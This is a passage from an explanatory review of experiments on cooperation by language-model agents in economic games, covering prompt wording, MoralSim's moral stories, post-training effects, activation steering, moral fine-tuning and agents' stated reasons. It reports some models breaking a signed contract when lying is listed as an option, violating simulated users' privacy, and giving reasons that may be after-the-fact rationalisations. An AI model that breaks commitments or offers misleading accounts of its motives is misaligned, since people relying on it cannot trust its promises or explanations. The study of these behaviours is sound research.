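| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | always cooperate | Forgiver | always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Forgiver | nearly always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
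| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | nearly always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | always cooperate | always cooperate | always cooperate | always cooperate | Forgiver |

Much of this is obedience to instructions. When Phelps and Russell told GPT-3.5 that it was selfless, it always cooperated, which shows that it knows how a selfless agent behaves. All five models also exploited the other agent when told to. Exploiting someone for points is hardly wrong if both sides regard it as a game, so even a person of firm principles might do it.

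The instruction to maximise one's own points is more revealing, because constant defection is often a poor way to follow it. The prompt said that the interaction would last several rounds, and constant defection then does better only against partners who retaliate too little. GPT-5 and Llama, which continued to reward cooperation, served the stated goal better than the three models that stopped.

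If Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o had worked out how to earn the most points, they would have had good reason to keep cooperating with a partner who had just cooperated. Their defection looks more like a response to the competitive tone of "your own" than the result of such a calculation. Two other experiments support this interpretation. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents almost the same goal, mostly let them reason before acting, and found a good deal of cooperation in repeated games. The small reasoning models tested by Jung and colleagues reciprocated more reliably when reminded to maximise their total across rounds. Instructions with nearly the same meaning can raise or lower cooperation, depending on the model and on whether the wording draws attention to rivalry or to later rounds.

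The same evidence makes it harder to infer selfishness from the defections. A model that associates some words with competition and others with fairness may have no settled preference between its own points and its partner's. Its cooperation under the neutral prompt would then reflect what the phrase "an interaction with another agent" usually implies in human writing.

### People respond to names too

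People's choices also depend on what a game is called. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had participants play the same prisoner's dilemma under one of two names, and those who played the "Community Game" cooperated more than those who played the "Wall Street Game". Lorè and Heydari cite this study as a reason for their own experiment.

The cooperative players could have had real concern for others even if the game's name affected their choices. A name can change what players expect, and a conditional cooperator who expects her partner to defect in the Wall Street Game will defect too. A name can also change what players think they owe each other. A woman committed to honesty can bluff at poker and still be honest with her sister, because she knows that poker players have agreed to be deceived.

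The same defence could be made for a language model, but an experimenter can test it. If the game's name changes what the model expects its partner to do, the effect should largely disappear in a one-shot game where the prompt says the partner has already cooperated. If the name changes what the model thinks the players have agreed to, the effect should weaken when the prompt says that neither player has accepted competitive rules. If the effect survives both statements, it would look more like a habit triggered by a word.

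Pal and colleagues' results give some evidence on whether agents defect because they expect their partner to defect. When told to think about winning, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o generally defected even if the partner had cooperated in the previous round. They could still have expected the partner to defect in the next round, but the simplest explanation is that they were following the instruction.

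### Stories in which defection is wrong

In the experiments so far, a player who defected broke no promise and harmed nobody outside the game. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, added such consequences in a set of simulations called MoralSim. They tested nine models in repeated two-player games, each with a neutral version and three moral stories:

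- In the contract story, two business partners have signed an agreement to report their earnings truthfully and share them.
- In the privacy story, two competing AI companies can respect or violate the privacy of their users. In the public goods version, they decide how much to pay into a fund that protects it.
- In the production story, two makers of a supposedly safe household cleaner can use a harmful but cheaper formula. In the public goods version, they pay for a shared facility that makes an ingredient safe.

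The prompts gave the agents no explicit goal, so their choices are less likely to reflect obedience to instructions, although an agent playing a company head may assume that profit matters. The other player was a program that always cooperated or always defected. In half the runs, an agent went bankrupt if its payoff in any month fell below 20. Backmann and colleagues ran each of the 32 combinations of conditions five times per model.

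All three stories used the same payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 88 customers want the household cleaner. If both companies use the safe formula, each gets 44. If only one uses the harmful formula, it gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both use it, journalists expose them, and each gets 30. With fewer than 80 customers, a company that used the safe formula while its competitor used the harmful one would get fewer than 20 and go bankrupt.

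The public goods game is less conventional because its pool does not grow. If John reports 93 and Kate reports nothing, John pays in 93 and each player receives 46.5, so contributing only moves money from one player to the other. In the contract story, an agent that wanted only the largest total would therefore have no reason to report its earnings, but an agent that kept its promises would. This makes the story a better test of promise-keeping than of generosity.

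The first two columns of figures below show average cooperation in the neutral games and in the moral stories. The other columns show truthful reporting in the contract story without the risk of bankruptcy. Agents named an amount in the public goods game and chose between reporting their true earnings and reporting zero in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Neutral games | Moral stories | Names an amount, honest partner | Names an amount, dishonest partner | Two options, honest partner |
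|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 98% | 90% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% | 100% | 72% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% | 100% | 12% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
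| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 17% | 0% |

Every model, even those that defected most, cooperated more in the moral stories than in the neutral games. The increase ranged from 8 percentage points for Qwen3 to 48 for GPT-4o. No model consistently behaved well, and Backmann and colleagues do not take any of the behaviour as evidence of genuine moral reasoning.

The last three columns show how easily a promise could lose its influence. All nine models almost always told an honest partner the truth when they had to name an amount. When the prompt listed "report zero earnings" as an option, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini and Qwen3 never told the truth, although they had signed the same contract. Backmann and colleagues suggest that listing an option may make it seem legitimate. The payoffs differ between the games, but both games reward dishonesty, so the payoffs don't explain why these three models kept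 their promise in only one of them.

In the version with amounts, a model could have reported its earnings by copying the figure from the statement in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 recognized that they could report less, because they did so with a dishonest partner. With an honest partner, they may have kept giving the obvious answer until something prompted them to reconsider. In the version with two options, recall may also have contributed to their dishonesty, since a list of two choices and four outcomes looks much more like a textbook prisoner's dilemma.

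The threat of bankruptcy lowered cooperation in all nine models on average. In the two-option contract game with an honest partner, o3-mini went from always telling the truth to never doing so. In the privacy story with a respectful competitor, Claude's cooperation fell from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. These agents faced ruin only if a partner who had always cooperated suddenly stopped, so their behaviour seems more cautious than the situation required, even though many people would excuse someone who broke a promise to avoid ruin. However, the agents could not know that the partner was a program that would never defect.

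To test whether exact wording mattered, Backmann and colleagues rewrote two of the prompts in three ways each and gave them to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Cooperation changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average. The test was not very demanding, because in three of the four combinations of model and prompt, cooperation was already at or very near 0 or 100 per cent with the original wording. Still, the result suggests that the models were responding to the story and not to particular phrases. All nine models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the percentages may not describe later models.

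### Cues and reasons

A person who responds to moral reasons would treat some of these situations differently from others. If a business partner breaks a contract, we might think we no longer have to keep our side of it. But if a competitor violates its users' privacy, we still have no right to violate our own users' privacy, because they have done nothing wrong.

GPT-4o's choices in the prisoner's dilemma initially seem to follow this principle. Without the risk of bankruptcy, it cooperated with a cheating business partner 7 per cent of the time, but it respected privacy 75 per cent of the time and used the safe formula 80 per cent of the time when its competitor did not. The payoffs were the same in all three cases. Claude showed the same pattern more weakly, at 10, 25 and 37 per cent.

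GPT-4o respected privacy only 40 per cent of the time when its competitor did, less often than when its competitor violated it. Concern for users does not explain this difference, but a motive to avoid exposure might. Journalists uncovered violations only if both companies committed them, so GPT-4o could violate privacy without a scandal if its competitor respected it, but had to respect privacy to avoid one if its competitor did not. Each version was run only five times, so chance is also a plausible explanation. GPT-4o also told a dishonest partner the truth every time it had to name an amount, so it did not consistently treat a broken contract as releasing it from its own obligations.

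Across the models, cooperation was usually highest in the contract story and lowest in the privacy story, even though violating privacy harms outsiders and breaking the contract harms only the other player. Backmann and colleagues suspect that the models cooperated more with a partner than with a competitor, just as GPT-4 cooperated more with friends in Lorè and Heydari's games. This fits a norm absorbed from human writing, that partners share and competitors fight, better than it fits a concern for everyone affected.

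Another approach is to give agents a way of thinking about what is right. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource such as a stock of fish. Many groups exhausted the resource, but groups lasted longer when the prompt had them consider what would happen if everyone acted alike. This reasoning, which philosophers call universalisation, resembles Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to follow the same rule. But the prompt also helps an agent see that overfishing will soon leave it with nothing, so a selfish agent that had overlooked this would fish less too. Using the same prompt in a one-shot public goods game would be a better test of moral motive, because the agent would still earn more by contributing nothing.

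Experiments come closest to identifying recall when a model follows a famous pattern that lowers its own payoff, as when Qwen3-32B defected in last rounds where cooperation had a higher payoff. Most of the other effects are consistent with models following a norm that certain words or settings evoke. Talk of winning produced defection even where defecting was a bad strategy, and whether DeepSeek-R1 kept its contract depended on whether the prompt listed breaking it as an option.

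To find out whether a model responds to moral reasons, an experimenter would need to remove the reason but keep the words. For example, the story could still mention the contract but add that both partners agreed last month to cancel it. The data could still be called "private chats", but the story could say that an engineer invented them for testing, so using them would harm nobody. A model that reacts to words like "contract" and "private" should cooperate as before, while one that cooperates because of the promise or the harm should recognize that these reasons no longer apply. MoralSim compares stories with and without moral content, but it has no pair that removes the moral reason while keeping the moral vocabulary.

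## Where in training does the cooperative tendency come from?

A model could learn to associate partners with sharing and contracts with honesty from human writing or, as Li and Shirado suggest, from developers who reward considerate answers. If the source is human writing, base models should already cooperate, since they have learned only to predict text. If it is developers' rewards, cooperation should appear or increase in post-training. Some developers publish their models from both before and after post-training. In comparisons of these models, post-training has lowered cooperation on average, but some of the base models' cooperation may be little more than a preference for a word or for the first option on a list.

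The comparison is imperfect because recent base models were also trained on a good deal of chatbot-written text, so not everything they learned before post-training came from people.

### Reading a prediction before it is complete

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers and passes it on. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into a probability for every possible next word. A technique called the logit lens applies that calculation after each layer to show what the model would predict if the remaining layers did not exist.

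In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) applied the logit lens to the 32-layer Llama 3 8B. The prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, gave the usual payoffs and listed between 5 and 24 earlier rounds in which both players had defected. After each layer, they compared the probabilities of only the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", scaled to add up to 1.

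Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the cooperative tendency exists before instruction training, which restrains it. In the base version of the model, the probability of "Cooperate" passed 0.60 by about the middle of the network, peaked near 0.99 and stayed high to the end. In a later run with the instruction-trained version, "Defect" was more likely through the first 24 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.95 in the second-to-last layer and fell to 0.39 in the last. They suggest that the tendency comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but present this as an interpretation, not a result.

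This fits the absorbed-norm explanation, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models, one game and essentially one prompt. The base model's readings also come from an older procedure. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated only the instructed model's readings with a better procedure, and that model's peak rose from about 0.80 to 0.95.

Two features of the prompt could also explain the difference. First, it told the model to maximise its own cumulative payoff. Instructed models are trained to follow instructions, so the instructed version may have predicted "Defect" more often because it followed this one better. Second, the prompt listed "Cooperate" before "Defect", and a base model might favour whichever word comes first. In the same study's games with neutral labels, the shape of the readings depended on which label came first.

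### A preference for a word

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also had four instruction-tuned models play 50-round games against copies of themselves. Llama 3 70B and two Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round, while Llama 3 8B cooperated in only 2 per cent. Removing the game's name or changing the payoffs hardly affected the three larger models, but renaming the options "Circle" and "Square" cut their cooperation to between 36 and 52 per cent. In six randomly generated dilemmas with the same neutral labels, it ranged from 0 to 39 per cent.

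The late rise in the probability of cooperating also disappeared with neutral labels. The payoffs were unchanged, so the rise was not a response to the partner's interests. It more likely comes from an association with the word "cooperate", which people mostly use for something good. A model could learn that association from human text without learning any norm about how to treat a partner.

The small model's defection also depended on wording. Llama 3 8B went from almost never cooperating to cooperating about half the time when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task, still with the options "Cooperate" and "Defect". If it always gave its most likely answer, it cooperated in every round of the neutral task. It had apparently been defecting because it recognised the prisoner's dilemma, as the recall explanation predicts.

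That result also casts doubt on the internal readings. The model's behaviour reversed, but the readings barely changed and still ended below 0.4 for "Cooperate". One reason may be that the readings came from plain text that asked for step-by-step reasoning, whereas the games used the model's normal chat format and asked for an immediate answer.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also write that the final readings of three models match how much each cooperated after reasoning step by step, but they describe Llama 3 70B's score of 0.00 as full cooperation. On their scale, 0 means that both players defected throughout, so Llama 3 70B had the most cooperative reading but cooperated least of the three in those games. The readings fit the games without step-by-step reasoning better, since the two larger models always cooperated there and the small one hardly ever did.

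### Changing the choice from inside

An internal reading may accompany a choice without causing it. To test for a cause, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos recorded the numbers at one layer of the instructed 8B model for two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, called a direction, specifies how much to raise or lower each number. Adding it at three layers raised the probability of "Cooperate" from 0.39 to as much as 0.97, and subtracting it lowered the probability to below 0.01. Fixing the direction's strength at a single layer moved the choice almost as far, from 0.00 to 0.93, and the model still wrote fluent text. Random directions had only erratic effects.

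This is good evidence that the direction can control which of the two words the model chooses, but weaker evidence that it represents cooperation. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting the stag together, while hunting hare is safe and needs no partner. Adding the direction pushed the model towards hare, but a general willingness to cooperate should have pushed it towards stag.

When the researchers repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, the new directions closely resembled one another but had almost nothing in common with the original direction. Fixing the strength of a new direction barely changed the model's choice. None of these tests used the base model, so they are not evidence that its cooperative tendency works the same way.

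Even a perfect version of this experiment would find a cause of cooperation without identifying the motive. If we found the nerve cells that lead Kant's shopkeeper to charge a fair price, we still wouldn't know whether he did it because it was right or because it was good for business. But finding a cause can rule out some motives. A mechanism that stops producing cooperation when only the labels change is unlikely to be concern for the other player.

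### What a longer record does

A disposition that appears in a single choice may not last through a long game. Liu and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and game in long repeated play. In 18 of them, cooperation declined as the prompt showed more past rounds, an effect they call the "memory curse".

Some of the declines were steep. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published weights, cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80. But the count of 18 also includes small declines, such as Mistral 7B's from 38 to 35 per cent in the trust game, because it covers every combination in which cooperation fell below 95 per cent at any history length.

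The larger GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, regardless of how many past rounds it was shown. In the public goods game, its contributions fell from 75 to 4 per cent as the number of past rounds shown grew from two to 80. A single fixed level of kindness can't explain both results.

The content of the record of past rounds mattered more than its length. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Conditional cooperators would respond this way, but so would a model that continues the pattern in its prompt.

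Another version paired two copies of the same model, one of which saw two past rounds and the other 80. In the trust game, the copy of Llama 4 Scout that saw 80 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner. The two copies had identical training, so the length of the record determined how much any disposition from training affected their choices.

### Seven families before and after post-training

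Every model in that experiment had already been through post-training. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) at three stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. The prompts gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and set the goal of a high long-run payoff.

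Across six games, showing models forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the final stage. In six of the seven model families, the decline was larger after training than in the base model. Most of the increase in the decline therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, where models imitate example answers, and not from the later training with rewards.

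Post-trained models cooperated less when they could see forty rounds. In a three-player donation game, average cooperation fell from roughly 54 per cent in base models to 13–16 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 9–12 per cent after the final stage. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the cooperative tendency comes from pretraining and that post-training removes much of it.

The base models differ greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. The next table gives cooperation rates with forty visible rounds in two games: a public goods game where each contributed unit returns 0.6 to every player, and a donation game where the total benefit is twice the donor's cost. Each entry lists the rates for the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after the final stage, in that order.

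| Family | Public goods game | Donation game |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% → 35% → 35% | 100% → 10% → 6% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% → 34% → 4% | 96% → 6% → 2% |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | 99% → 38% → 27% | 81% → 14% → 7% |
| Mistral / Zephyr | 48% → 56% → 91% | 50% → 26% → 14% |
| InternLM2 | 37% → 43% → 49% | 42% → 29% → 32% |
| Qwen3 / Nemotron-Cascade | 18% → 56% → 53% | 0% → 3% → 2% |
| OLMo 3 | 10% → 8% → 13% | 2% → 0% → 1% |

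In the public goods game, post-training greatly lowered cooperation in three families, raised it in three others and changed it little in OLMo 3. The average for base models is high only because three of them contributed nearly every time. All seven base models were trained on large amounts of human text, so if that text instilled a common norm of cooperation, it is odd that their contribution rates were at opposite ends of the scale.

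The most cooperative base models may not have been responding to the games. SmolLM2's base model cooperated about 99 per cent of the time in the public goods and donation games, whatever the payoffs. But in the traveler's dilemma, where claiming a high amount is the cooperative choice, its average claim was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. Nearly always picking the first option on a list would produce both results if the lists began with contributing and with the lowest claim, whereas generosity would not explain the low claims. Liu and colleagues numbered the options in that order in their earlier study, on which *CoopShift* builds.

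OLMo 3's base model behaves more as if it understands the incentives. It seldom contributed to the public good, but it joined a shared project about 96 per cent of the time when joining was profitable if enough others joined. In a game where one volunteer was enough to benefit everyone, its rate of volunteering fell from 83 to 30 per cent as the cost of volunteering rose. Some strategic behaviour may therefore be present before post-training.

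On average, post-training made models more sensitive to payoffs. As the return on each contribution to the public good fell from 0.8 to 0.4, contributions dropped from 60 to 57 per cent in base models and from 42 to 31 per cent in the final post-trained models. The choices of a model that ignores payoffs reveal neither a moral nor a selfish motive. Post-training may therefore lower cooperation partly by teaching models to understand the game.

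Liu and colleagues also tested whether models respond to the prospect of future rounds. They gave models the same records and described the current round either as the last or as almost certain to be followed by another. In a game about sharing a resource, the prospect of more rounds increased restraint by 6 percentage points in base models, 14 after supervised fine-tuning and 25 after the final stage. Although this pattern looks like growing strategic sense, the prospect of more rounds barely changed average contributions to the public good. It also lowered claims in the traveler's dilemma, which a strategic player hoping for future cooperation has no obvious reason to do.

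A longer comparison within one model family shows that cooperation can change without being a training goal. NVIDIA published Nemotron-Cascade as it stood after each of six post-training steps. After training on human preferences, the model cooperated 39 per cent of the time across five games with forty visible rounds. The next step rewarded it for obeying explicit constraints on its answers. Cooperation rose to 53 per cent, while the model almost stopped responding to how much payoff it gave up by cooperating. Nothing in the description of that step concerns generosity, so the rise looks more like a side effect than something the model learned about morality.

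### Differences between companies

Companies rarely publish the base versions of their largest models, so evidence about those models is indirect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models performed similarly in coordination games, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. The coefficient was 0.11 for strategic depth, which is how many steps of other players' reasoning a model takes into account. But cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

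The study attributes the agreement to logical and formal material that all the models absorbed in pretraining, and the disagreement mainly to each company's training process. This is plausible because the companies' pretraining texts overlap heavily while their post-training differs. Results from the donor game also hint at an effect of company training, since new Claude agents became more generous than their predecessors while new GPT-4o agents became less generous. But companies also choose different pretraining data and model sizes, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these choices from those of post-training because it doesn't include base models.

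Cooperation varied widely even within a company. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated 39 to 40 per cent of the time and its larger models 69 to 72 per cent. Google's rate rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The study reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. That trend depends on the choice of small models, since the larger and later GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time.

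The prompt can affect cooperation as much as which company made the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8 per cent of the time here, but nearly always in Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating meant giving points to a partner. A model's cooperation rate in one set of games is therefore weak evidence about what its company's training has instilled in general.

The models differ more in the last rounds of ten-round games. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost every time at the start and still cooperated in 56 to 57 per cent of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for the Claude models, but concedes that they may not have applied backward induction. If the difference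 comes from training, the same general method has produced both a model that stops cooperating as soon as nobody can retaliate and models that often continue.

### Steering a model towards altruism

Researchers can change one model's disposition and observe the effect, instead of comparing finished models. Sun and Zhang (2026) did this with Qwen 2.5-7B in *Persona Vectors in Games*. They gave the model 50 moral dilemmas with prompts that called for either altruistic or selfish answers, recorded its activations in both cases, and took the average difference. They then added multiples of this "persona vector" to its activations while it played one-shot games with ordinary prompts.

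In a dictator game with 100 dollars, the model gave away 15 dollars on average without steering and up to 55 with it. The game had no later round in which the model could be repaid, so a strategic reason for the increase is unlikely. With steering, the model also cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma.

Steering the model away from altruism had weak effects, and doing so strongly even increased giving. Sun and Zhang infer that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model. The unsteered model may also have had little generosity to remove, because its activations already resembled those it produced under selfish prompts.

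A similar vector for forgiveness worked less well. As its strength increased, another model rated the answers as more forgiving, but in several games the choices became less forgiving. In a trust game after a betrayal, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious 30 dollars or so. Someone who read only the language would have concluded that the steering worked.

Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for a model's own generosity and for how generous it expects others to be. The expectation vectors changed the model's predictions about other players more than the generosity vectors did, and they may be more useful for studying motive. An experimenter could raise only a model's expectations of its partner and see whether it then cooperates more, as a conditional cooperator should.

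Steering can make the model generous, so the model has an internal state that can produce generosity, but that state need not be concern for others. The altruism vector comes from answers the model gave when told to be altruistic, so adding it may have much the same effect as telling the model to play an altruist. It would help distinguish concern from role-play to keep the steering constant and vary how much the recipient gains from each dollar, much as Cabral and colleagues varied the other player's gain.

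### Training on moral rewards

Steering lasts only while the vector is applied, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two moral theories. The deontological reward penalised the agent for defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, and was otherwise zero. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points.

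The two rewards create different incentives for how to treat a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two players' combined score is 6 if the agent cooperates with a cooperator and 5 if it exploits one. Against a defector, the combined score is 5 if the agent cooperates and 2 if it defects. A utilitarian agent should therefore cooperate whatever its partner does. The deontological agent's reward gives it a reason not to betray a cooperator, but no reason to prefer either action after its partner has defected.

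Tennant and colleagues report that moral rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the strategies learned through these rewards carried over to other two-player games. Developers can therefore train a model to cooperate after pretraining, without relying on a cooperative disposition learned from the pretraining text. This doesn't show that cooperation in commercial models came from such training, since nobody outside the companies knows exactly what rewards they used.

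Transfer to new games makes it less likely that the agent memorised a single answer. But an agent trained on the utilitarian reward may weigh the players' total payoff, or it may have learned that one kind of option usually earns a reward. A donor game in which the recipient gets less than the donor gives up would distinguish between these, since only an agent that weighs the total should stop giving.

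Moral rewards can also make the agent's motive harder to classify. During training, the agent's updates depended on its reward, so one could describe its cooperation as pursuit of its own score. After training, it receives no more rewards. If it still cooperates when doing so loses it points in the game, its disposition no longer depends on gain, even though rewards produced it.

### A payoff with a Kantian term

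Wei Lu, Daniel Chen and Christian Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards. They generated small sets of example decisions, one for a player who cares only about its own payoff and one for a player with an additional moral preference. That preference comes from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who call such a player *homo moralis*. In its basic form, the player maximises

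(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x),

where π(x, y) is the player's own payoff when it chooses x and the other player chooses y. The second term, π(x, x), is what the player would earn if the other player made the same choice. The weight κ (kappa) runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the player is purely selfish, and at 1 it does whatever would be best for it if everyone did the same.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who expects its partner to cooperate values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, so it cooperates if κ is at least 1/2. If it expects its partner to defect, it values cooperating at 3κ and defecting at 1, so it cooperates if κ is at least 1/3.

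The function does not include the other player's payoff, so a player with a high κ cooperates out of something like duty rather than concern for its partner. Raising only the partner's payoff would not make it cooperate more readily.

Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o cooperated more than people do and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini came closer to maximising its own payoff. Fine-tuning on selfish or moral examples moved the agents' choices in the corresponding direction. Because fine-tuning instilled selfishness as readily as morality, its effects are stronger evidence of how malleable these dispositions are than of which one a model started with.

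Economists also estimate the weights in such functions from a player's choices. The estimates summarise behaviour compactly, but they can mislead about motive. If cooperation were always listed first, a model that always picked the first option would appear to have a κ of 1. SmolLM2's base model could look like a perfect Kantian in the donation game for this reason.

Intermediate values of κ allow a better test because they predict an unusual pattern of play. When κ is 0.4, a player who expects the other to cooperate values defecting at 3.4 and cooperating at 3. If the player expects defection, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1. The player should therefore exploit cooperators and cooperate with defectors, which is the reverse of tit-for-tat. Neither a habit of kindness nor the textbook advice to reciprocate would produce that pattern. A model that showed it in unfamiliar games after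 fine-tuning would probably have learned the function itself, whereas a model that became friendlier to everyone would have learned only that its examples contained a lot of cooperation.

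## Do the agents' stated reasons show their motive?

An experimenter can also ask an agent why it cooperated. In the public goods game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B contributed all 20 of its tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". It added that a large contribution might influence how the others rewarded and punished it, possibly to its benefit. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use this passage to illustrate pro-social reasoning, but an agent interested only in its own tokens could have given the same reasons.

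The agent's arithmetic was also poor. At a return of about 0.23 per token, the agent lost about 15.4 tokens by contributing 20, and could recover them only through rewards from the others. The agent may have been selfish and miscalculated. Or it may have had a habit of contributing and explained it in terms of payoffs because the prompt was full of them.

### What the labels count

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort thousands of such explanations into 15 categories, and each explanation could go in more than one. The table shows how often some of these categories appeared when agents decided how much to contribute. The increasingly cooperative agents were built on the four non-reasoning models, and o1-mini is the only model the paper names as increasingly defecting.

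| Reason given for the contribution | Increasingly cooperative agents | Increasingly defecting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Economic reasoning of any kind | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| Playing a Nash equilibrium | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Free riding | 0.1% | 28.3% |
| Reputation | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Moral considerations | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues interpret the 63-point gap in the first row as a difference between pro-social and self-interested motivation. But the judge was told to label a decision pro-social if the agent justified it, even partly, as a way to foster better cooperation. That label would also fit Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices to keep his customers. When the cooperative agents explained their own contributions, they cited higher payoffs 84.5 per cent of the time and moral considerations, such as fairness or duty, only 1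 per cent of the time. They could evidently write about fairness, since they cited moral considerations 35 per cent of the time when deciding whom to reward or punish.

Part of the gap just reflects how the agents behaved. An agent that has to justify contributing everything can hardly cite free riding as its reason, whatever led it to contribute. The prompts also showed each agent its own explanations from the previous five rounds, so it may have been repeating those. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against taking the behaviour as evidence of intent or moral reasoning.

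### Reasons from agents told to collect points

Tewolde and colleagues used the same method with a new list of 15 justifications. The judge was GPT-5.2, one of the models they tested. The agents most often justified their decisions by citing their own payoff or an equilibrium strategy from game theory. In the public goods game, about 90 per cent of the explanations mentioned the agent's own payoff. Conformity to social norms and dislike of unequal payoffs almost never appeared. In the one-shot games, only a few responses, all from Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, contained arguments based on trust or the common good.

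These agents were told to maximise their total points, so their explanations show that they understood the task and could see when cooperation would help, but not what they would have cared about without that instruction.

The categories also make some motives hard to detect. An agent counted as conforming to a norm only if it considered what others expected or what people usually do, but someone who returns favours out of habit seldom thinks about either. The list had no category for duty, so an agent that thought exploiting its partner would be wrong didn't clearly fit any category. The judge found almost no misunderstanding of the rules, but it looked for expressed confusion, which an agent that confidently misreads a rule wouldn't show.

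Agents that give the same reason may act differently. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents playing a repeated game could apologise and select a reason for doing so, such as repairing trust. Claude, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Mistral agents could all select that reason, but they differed substantially in how often the next round ended in mutual cooperation, even when the preceding round had the same outcome. The reason alone therefore did little to predict what an agent would do next.

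### Taking the reasons away

If a written reason drives a choice, removing it should change the choice. Li and Shirado's experiment suggests that writing out reasoning can change a choice, since GPT-4o contributed much less when it did so first. But three other comparisons showed little change.

Tewolde and colleagues told one version of Gemini 3 Flash to answer without any explanation. In the repeated games it scored 0.65 on their scale, where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, and the version that reasoned scored 0.63. Payoffs also depend on the partners, so these scores are only a rough guide to how similarly the two versions played.

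Liu and colleagues ran their long repeated games with and without written reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma without it, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 97 per cent of the time when the prompt included two past rounds and 25 per cent when it included 80. With written reasoning, the figures were 92 and 21 per cent. The fall in cooperation apparently did not depend on the reasons the model wrote, although a reasoning model may still deliberate before giving an answer that contains no reasons.

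The third comparison comes from an incidental difference between two prompts that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used. The main prompt asked for the reasoning before the contribution, while an alternative prompt, which described the game as a community project, asked for the contribution first. Llama contributed 18.7 tokens on average under the main prompt and 18.8 under the alternative, where the explanation cannot have caused the contribution because it came afterward. However, the alternative prompt had only one run, and describing the game as a community project could also have changed contributions.

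Explanations can still match behaviour closely. In the task where agents could help one another without losing anything themselves, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* examined 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote before acting. Withholding or bargaining came up in 39.3 per cent of the thoughts from OpenAI's o3, which often withheld help, and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The paper treats this as evidence of deliberate strategy but concedes that models may rationalise their choices, in which case an agent that had already settled on withholding help would write the same thoughts.

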